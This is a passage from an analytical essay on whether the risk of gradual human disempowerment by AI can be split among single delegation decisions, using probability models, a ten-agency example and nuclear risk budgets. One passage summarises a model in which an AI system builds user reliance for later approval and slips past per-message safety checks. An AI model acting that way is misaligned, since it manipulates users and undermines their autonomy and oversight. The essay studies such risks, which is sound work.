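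According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Kulveit and colleagues list finding the tipping points among their research priorities. They can argue that a danger exists without knowing where those points are. An agency that calls its own delegation superfluous needs to know more, because it is claiming that the others will pass the threshold without it.

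### Models of the process

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a flowchart for each of six risks. In the one for gradual loss of control, capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from paid work, so they can no longer afford what they need and lose their autonomy. Chin classifies this risk as unintentional, arising from many agents, and non-linear, meaning that feedback and interactions can make the result disproportionate to its causes.

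The flowchart helps show where governments could intervene. Chin thinks they would mostly have to intervene late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs, because the capable systems at the start are largely desirable. But the flowchart treats the displacement of human labour as a single event, when it would consist of millions of decisions by employers. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities.

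Chin also classifies the harm as falling mainly on those directly involved. This is true if everyone who uses AI counts as involved, but an office that delegates to AI bears very little of the resulting harm, which is one reason the office is likely to ignore it.

Chin offers the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a historical parallel. One large sell order, followed by the reactions of trading algorithms, briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the American stock market. The crash took minutes after traders had spent years automating, which makes it a good example of a long build-up with a sudden result. It doesn't illustrate permanent loss well, because prices rebounded within half an hour.

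Sienicki and Sienicki's model uses more mathematics but provides no more numerical estimates. They give schematic risk scores to four routes to catastrophe: AI systems with the wrong objectives, human misuse, failures within organisations, and competitive pressure. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any catastrophe, so they put it in a separate term of their probability formula, to which they assign no value. They also haven't calibrated their scale of human agency, and anyone using it would first have to decide whose influence counts and over which decisions.

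Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures disempowerment continuously, for one person who takes advice from one AI system. The person might at first check the system's driving directions, then stop checking because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way without them. Let *ε* be the proportion of the time that the person does what the system advises. It changes with each exchange:

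new *ε* = (1 − *δ*) × old *ε* + *η* × (1 − old *ε*)

Here *η* is how strongly a message builds reliance, and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. Oberman's index of disempowerment is the difference between what the person could originally have achieved alone and what they can now expect to achieve, judged by their original goals. A helpful system can lower the index by giving good advice.

In Oberman's model, the AI system earns approval from the user, and users who rely on it approve more readily. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it earns less approval now but leads to more later. In a numerical example, each such message closes a fraction *η* = 0.01 of the remaining gap to full reliance, and reliance does not fade. If the system's memory is wiped after every 15 exchanges, building reliance never benefits the system, but with 16 exchanges it does. If its memory is never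 wiped, the system does best by building reliance for 64 exchanges, until the user follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

The first message raises the person's reliance by one percentage point and the 64th by about half a point. If someone blocked one of the 64 and the system sent no replacement, final reliance would be about half a point lower, so each message is a but-for cause of a small part of the effect. But a system following the best policy would send another such message later and reach the same level. Blocking a single message would then only delay the result, just as a refusal by the tax office only delays a supplier that can sell to the customs office instead.

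A safety check on individual messages does not help either. The check Oberman examines limits how far a message can shift behaviour, but the limit rises with the person's current reliance, so every message passes. An outside limit on total reliance works better because it restricts how much control the person can lose from then on. Wiping the system's memory often enough also works better because it removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither safeguard undoes harm that has already happened.

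This model is the most exact of the three, but its figures are illustrative rather than measured from real users. It also leaves out changes in what the person wants and the loss of skills they no longer practise. It cannot be applied to a whole society just by adding people together, because the officials who would enforce a limit on reliance may depend on the same AI systems for advice.

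## Can probability be allocated to single steps?

None of those models gives a probability for a single delegation. A risk analyst can divide a total probability exactly among steps only when each step could cause the loss by itself and the steps are independent, meaning that what happens at one does not change the chances at the others.

### When each step could cause the loss alone

Suppose three laboratories store the same virus, and an escape from any of them would start an epidemic. Over ten years, the chances of an escape are 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The country avoids an epidemic only if all three contain the virus, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4 per cent. The risk is therefore 49.6 per cent. In general, if *p*₁ is the chance that the first step causes the loss, *p*₂ the chance that the second does, and so on, the total risk *P* is:

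*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The laboratories' chances add up to 60 per cent, which is too high because it counts decades with more than one escape more than once. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln(1 − *P*) = −ln(1 − *p*₁) − ln(1 − *p*₂) − … − ln(1 − *p*ₙ)

The three terms are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.357. They add up exactly to 0.685, which corresponds to a risk of 49.6 per cent. On this scale the laboratories' shares are 15, 33 and 52 per cent.

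These shares are more than a convention, because each term depends on only one laboratory. Closing the riskiest laboratory raises the chance of avoiding an epidemic from 50.4 to 72 per cent. If the other two had already closed, closing it would raise that chance from 70 to 100 per cent. Both increases are by the same factor, 1/0.7.

Even here, each laboratory's share differs from the number of percentage points that closing it would save. Closing only one laboratory would lower the risk by 5.6, 12.6 or 21.6 points, depending on which one, and these add up to 39.8 rather than 49.6. The discrepancy almost disappears when the risks are small. Ten independent steps with a 0.1 per cent risk each carry a total risk of 0.996 per cent, close to their sum of 1 per cent.

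### Independence in models of AI risk

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, use the product formula to calculate the chance that AI systems' actions in a given period lead to an irreversible loss. They argue that a low error rate does not guarantee a low risk when there are many actions. If each of a million actions had a one in a million chance of causing such a loss, the total risk would be 63 per cent.

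Shu and Wei assume that the actions are independent once the state of the whole system is known. This may be reasonable for a short period, but in their model each decision can change which permissions AI systems have and which decisions they handle next. An analyst would therefore have to recalculate the probabilities after every period. Shu and Wei also define each probability as the chance that an action "contributes to" an irreversible loss, but the formula is correct only if each contribution is enough by itself to cause the loss. In the ten-agency example, one delegation can contribute to the loss of control only together with five others.

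Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate an expected loss for each decision instead:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average size of the harm

The chance that a failure causes harm depends on how much the organisation has automated, since a person who checks the output may catch the mistake. Expected losses can be added even when the decisions influence each other, so a bank can total the expected losses on a million loans without assuming that borrowers default independently. But the ten agencies share one loss rather than each having its own, as the loans do.

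The formula further assumes that the degree of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah accept that this may be wrong if, for instance, organisations test their most automated systems more thoroughly. The formula also assumes that harm occurs only when a system fails. This fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because people could lose influence even if every AI system did its job well.

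Their main example also shows why the effects of separate safeguards do not add up. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah estimate that better human oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, a reduction of 83 per cent, and that better testing would have cut it to $45 million, a reduction of 90 per cent. The two reductions total 173 per cent, much like the fractions for smoking and asbestos. (The estimates are rough. To obtain them, Srivastava and Sah treat the loss that actually occurred as if it were the expected loss.)

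Some evidence also suggests that AI systems' errors are not independent. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, compared statistical models that ignore an AI agent's earlier errors with models that have a memory, in which each error temporarily raises the expected rate of further errors. The models with a memory better predicted the timing of the 52 errors in 78 recorded coding sessions that the researchers had not used to fit the models. Models with a memory also did better on a second dataset of about 9,000 decisions.

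Yan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and clustering does not prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task could cause both. Under either explanation, the product formula fails unless the chance assigned to each step accounts for earlier errors or the difficulty of the task. Chin recommends traditional risk techniques only for linear risks. For non-linear risks, such as gradual loss of control, Chin suggests methods that examine how the parts of a system interact.

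### Ten agencies that decide independently

Independence alone does not rescue the allocation if the steps cause the loss only in combination. Suppose each of the ten agencies delegates with the same probability *p*, whatever the others do. A regulator can prevent one delegation by requiring a chosen agency to keep its human officials. This makes a difference only if that agency would have delegated and exactly five of the other nine do:

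reduction in risk = *p* × 126 *p*⁵ (1 − *p*)⁴

The second factor, 126 *p*⁵ (1 − *p*)⁴, is the chance that the agency is decisive. The results depend heavily on *p*:

| | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that humans lose control | 0.015% | 37.7% | 99.8% |
| Chance that one agency is decisive | 0.083% | 24.6% | 0.74% |
| Reduction from preventing one delegation (percentage points) | 0.0083 | 12.3 | 0.67 |
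| That reduction as a fraction of the risk | 56% | 33% | 0.67% |
| Total of the ten fractions | 563% | 326% | 6.7% |

When each agency has a 90 per cent chance of delegating, the loss of control is almost certain, but preventing one agency from delegating lowers the risk by only 0.67 points. Ten such reductions total less than 7 points, which leaves more than 90 points of the risk unallocated. When each agency has a 10 per cent chance of delegating, the risk is tiny, and preventing one from delegating removes more than half of it. The ten reductions then add up to more than five times the total risk.

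Both results follow from the chance that an agency's choice is decisive, which happens only when exactly five of the other nine agencies delegate. At 90 per cent, more than five of them nearly always delegate. At 10 per cent, as many as five hardly ever do. But if humans do lose control in the 10 per cent case, there is a 94 per cent chance that exactly six agencies delegated, in which case each of the six was necessary.

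The total of the ten fractions is the average number of but-for causes when humans lose control. With exactly six delegations there are six such causes, and with seven or more there are none. If each agency has a 10 per cent chance of delegating, the average is 5.63, and at 90 per cent it is 0.067. At about 74 per cent, the average happens to be one, so the fractions add up to 100 per cent. Even a small change in the agencies' chances would move the total away from 100 per cent, so this case doesn't show that the method divides the risk properly.

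### Replacement and common causes

These figures assume that nobody else reacts when the regulator stops an agency. If each agency's chance is 50 per cent, preventing one delegation lowers the risk by 12.3 percentage points. But if the supplier then has a 90 per cent chance of selling the same system to a reserve agency with equal authority, only a tenth of that effect remains, and the risk falls by 1.2 points. As the chance of replacement approaches certainty, the effect approaches zero.

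A common cause can weaken the effect of one step even if no other step would replace it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, distinguishes three ways many insured parties can suffer losses together. They may all rely on one component that fails. An outside event, such as a court ruling that widens liability, may affect them all. Losses may also arise from interactions, for example when one bank's AI agent deals with another's.

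For the ten agencies, the shared event might be the release of a cheap and capable AI system. Suppose the release has an even chance of happening. Each agency has a 90 per cent chance of delegating if it does and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. Each agency's overall chance of delegating is still 50 per cent, but the other results change greatly:

| | Independent decisions | Shared release |
|---|---|---|
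| Each agency's overall chance of delegating | 50% | 50% |
| Risk that humans lose control | 37.7% | 49.9% |
| Reduction from preventing one delegation | 12.3 points | 0.34 points |
| Reduction from preventing the release | – | 49.9 points |

With a shared release, usually either nearly all the agencies delegate or hardly any do, so it is rare for exactly five of the other nine to delegate. Preventing the release would lower the risk about 150 times as much as preventing one agency from delegating, and would leave a risk of 0.015 per cent. A regulator who added up the ten agencies' separate effects would get 3.4 percentage points and badly underestimate how much policy could lower the risk.

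Another developer might also release a similar system if the first did not. If the chance of that were 90 per cent, preventing the original release would lower the risk by only about 5 percentage points. That is still far more than preventing one delegation would, but an agreement covering both developers may then be the decision that matters most.

### Following the forecast

An analyst can make the parts add up by recording how much the forecast changes as each decision becomes known. Suppose the agencies decide one after another, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of delegating. Before anyone has decided, the risk is 37.7 per cent. If the first six all delegate, the forecast changes as follows:

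| Delegations so far | Risk that humans lose control | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | – |
| 1 | 50.0% | 12.3 |
| 2 | 63.7% | 13.7 |
| 3 | 77.3% | 13.7 |
| 4 | 89.1% | 11.7 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 7.8 |
| 6 | 100% | 3.1 |

The increases add up to exactly the 62.3 points between the original forecast and certainty. The method therefore counts no part of the risk twice and assigns none to agencies that delegate after the loss is certain.

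However, this method assigns the original 37.7 per cent to no agency. That figure comes from the forecaster's expectation that many agencies would delegate. If the forecaster had given each agency a 90 per cent chance of delegating, the risk would have started at 99.8 per cent, and the six delegations together would have added less than 0.2 percentage points. The method therefore assigns less of the risk to a harmful act the more widely people expect it.

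The increases also depend on the order of the decisions. Suppose the first four agencies refuse and the other six then delegate. The refusals bring the forecast down to 1.6 per cent, and each delegation doubles it, to 3.1, 6.3, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 per cent. The sixth delegation adds 50 points in this order, compared with 3.1 in the table. The larger figure is a reasonable description of what the last agency faced, because it could see that its choice would decide the outcome, but it is less suitable for dividing a bill among six agencies that did the same thing. Averaging over every possible order, as Shapley shares do, would remove the difference, but the average would no longer describe the choices the agencies faced.

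A more serious problem is that a forecast changes with evidence as well as with causes. In the shared-release example, suppose the analyst does not know whether the release has happened and then learns that one agency has delegated. The chance that the release has happened rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the forecast of losing control rises from 49.9 to 89.9 per cent. Most of that 40-point increase comes from what the delegation indicates about the other nine agencies.

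If a minister had ordered that agency to delegate for reasons unrelated to the release, the analyst would have learned nothing about the release, and the forecast would have risen by only 0.07 points. That is the effect of the delegation itself. The rest of the 40-point rise came from what the analyst inferred about the release, so a regulator who blocked the delegation to remove 40 points of risk would remove only 0.07.

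### Ranking components by importance

Engineers have long ranked the parts of a system by how much they matter to its safety. Their measures apply directly to the ten agencies if we treat each delegation as a component failure and the loss of human control as a system failure.

Birnbaum importance is the difference between a system's chance of failure when a component has failed and its chance of failure when that component is working. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) calls it the most popular measure for systems with independent components. For one of the ten agencies, it is the chance that exactly five of the others delegate, in which case the agency's own delegation would pass the but-for test. This is the decisive chance in the table of independent decisions.

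If nobody knows how likely the components are to fail, an engineer can count combinations instead. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) compares two ways of doing this. Weighting every combination of the other components equally gives each agency 24.6 per cent, the same as if the others tossed coins. Weighting the combinations by the orders in which components could fail gives each agency a tenth, its Shapley share.

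Fussell–Vesely importance is closer to the NESS test. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) defines it as the probability that a component's failure contributes to the system's failure, given that the system fails. A failure contributes if it belongs to a minimal cut set, a group of failures that together bring the system down but would not if any one of them were removed. Whenever humans lose control, every agency that delegated belongs to such a group. Each agency's importance is therefore the probability that it delegated, given that humans lost control.

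That chance is 61 per cent if each agency had a 10 per cent chance of delegating, and 90 per cent if each had a 90 per cent chance. *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) describes the measure as the proportion of the total probability of failure attributable to one event. That description could lead readers to expect the agencies' figures to add up to 100 per cent, but they total about 606 per cent in the first case and 901 per cent in the second.

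When failures are rare, Fussell–Vesely importance is close to the fraction of risk that would disappear if one component never failed. For agencies that each have a 10 per cent chance of delegating, the first measure is 61 per cent and the second is 56 per cent. When the chance is 90 per cent, the first is 90 per cent and the second is 0.67 per cent. A measure that works well for reliable valves and pumps could therefore mislead an analyst studying delegations that almost everyone expects.

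Such rankings apply to individual contributors and not to combinations, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018). The guide warns that engineers who rely on them could therefore dismiss every element of a group that is very important as a whole. It adds that no measure of a group's importance is widely accepted.

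The ten agencies illustrate this danger. If each has a 90 per cent chance of delegating, preventing one delegation lowers the risk by only 0.7 points, so a regulator who assessed each agency separately would dismiss all of them. But preventing a second delegation lowers the risk by a further 3 points, a third by 11, a fourth by 32 and a fifth by 53, which brings the risk to zero.

### Setting a budget instead

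A regulator does not always need to know whose risk it is. It can set a limit on the total and decide how much each new step may add. The NRC does this when the operator of a nuclear power station wants to change the plant's design or the way it runs. The main measure in the guide is the expected frequency of serious damage to the reactor core:

| Increase per reactor per year | What the NRC does |
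|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, normally without requiring a calculation of the total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for accidents that quickly release large amounts of radioactivity are ten times stricter. Small increases could still add up. A hundred changes that each add 1 in 1,000,000 would together use up a 1 in 10,000 limit. The guide therefore calls for operators to track the cumulative effect and to report approved or pending changes that are not yet in their model of the plant.

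Operators can also submit several related changes together, but must then assess both each change and the combined effect. A similar rule for AI would stop suppliers from splitting contracts to avoid review, if the regulator could identify which contracts belonged together.

Using a risk budget takes less information than dividing the risk into shares. The regulator has to estimate how much a proposed change would add to the current risk, but not how much of that risk is attributable to each earlier change. The drawback is that early applicants can use up the budget and leave nothing for later ones with better reasons. The regulator could reserve part of the budget or require new applicants to reduce a risk elsewhere, but whether to do either is a policy question that cannot be answered from the probabilities.

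In the ten-agency example, the budget could be a limit on the number of delegations. If the regulator allows no more than five, humans keep control, and nobody has to estimate any agency's chance of being decisive.

A count is also useful when the threshold is unknown. Suppose the number of delegations that would end human control is equally likely to be any whole number from one to ten. Before any agency acts, each planned delegation adds 10 percentage points to the risk, whatever the order. An analyst can divide the probability neatly in this version of the example because uncertainty about the threshold makes the risk of an all-or-nothing harm grow evenly. If the regulator would accept a risk of 20 per cent, it could allow two delegations.

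But the even division no longer holds once there is new information. If six agencies delegate and humans are still in control, the threshold must be seven, eight, nine or ten. The next delegation then carries a 25 per cent risk, and an agency that relied on the original figure would underestimate it. There is also no evidence that all thresholds are equally likely for gradual disempowerment.

The nuclear limits depend on detailed models of how plants fail. Even so, the NRC treats the limits as approximate and requires several layers of protection, partly to guard against failures that no model includes. A proposed NRC rule would add alternative criteria based on risk and performance. Nobody has comparably detailed models of how societies lose control to AI, so a numerical limit borrowed from nuclear safety would be much less reliable.

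*CENTRY* (2026) proposes risk budgets for AI that set an acceptable limit for each component of a system. It defines risk as the expected harm over a stated period and stresses that a model's risk can change with the data, the computing resources or the way people use the system. A regulator would therefore have to revise each component's figure after approval. Oberman similarly criticizes checking at launch that no single answer can do much harm, because the harm an answer can do changes as a user comes to rely more on the system.

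Another option is to limit the kind of authority people hand over. Shu and Wei would give AI systems no final authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters. They would also require outside approval before a system could expand its own powers faster than a small fixed rate. A regulator could enforce these limits without estimating the risk of each delegation, but it would still have to judge which decisions are irreversible.

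### What a figure for one step depends on

The analyst has to define the outcome before calculating its probability. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a specified event, the setting in which AI systems operate, a time period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate. Gradual disempowerment is not yet a specified event. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone.

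The size of the step matters as much. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that tests of an AI agent usually measure single attempts, whereas the risk of using it accumulates over many. Suppose an agent causes no accident in 300 independent tests. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this rules out an accident rate above about 1 per cent per attempt. But at a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one accident in 100 attempts would be 63 per cent. If an AI system settles claims, the same test record could therefore support a reassuring figure when the step is one claim and an alarming figure when the step is a year's work.

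The choice of baseline can double the risk attributed to a single step. If each of the ten agencies has an independent 50 per cent chance of delegating, a regulator that bans one agency from delegating lowers the risk from 37.7 to 25.4 per cent, a fall of 12.3 points. An agency that chooses to delegate instead of keeping its officials raises the risk from 25.4 to 50 per cent, a rise of 24.6 points. The second figure is twice the first because it measures the effect of certain delegation, rather than an even chance of it.

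How other people would respond can matter even more than the baseline. The ban's effect falls from 12.3 points to 1.2 if a reserve agency usually takes over. It could instead grow to the full 37.7 points if the ban persuaded four other agencies to keep their officials. These are all effects of the same ban, so an analyst who leaves out the responses is assuming that nobody would react, not measuring a more basic effect of the agency's step.

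Which of these figures to use depends on the purpose. Suppose an insurer covers a $1 billion loss that occurs if at least six agencies delegate, and charges each agency the amount by which the expected cost would fall if that agency did not delegate. If every agency has a 90 per cent chance of delegating, the insurer collects $67 million to cover an expected cost of $998 million. If every agency has a 10 per cent chance, it collects about $827,000 to cover an expected cost of about $147,000. Charging each agency an equal share of the expected cost would cover it exactly in both cases, but would not help a regulator decide which agency to stop.

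A complete statement about one of the ten agencies would therefore be that if it delegates this year instead of keeping its officials, the chance that at least six agencies delegate rises from 25.4 to 50 per cent, provided that each of the other nine has an independent even chance of delegating and none of them reacts. The figures are exact only because the example supplies all the assumptions. For a real office, the answer depends mostly on how likely other organisations are to delegate and how they would react, which are the hardest parts to estimate.
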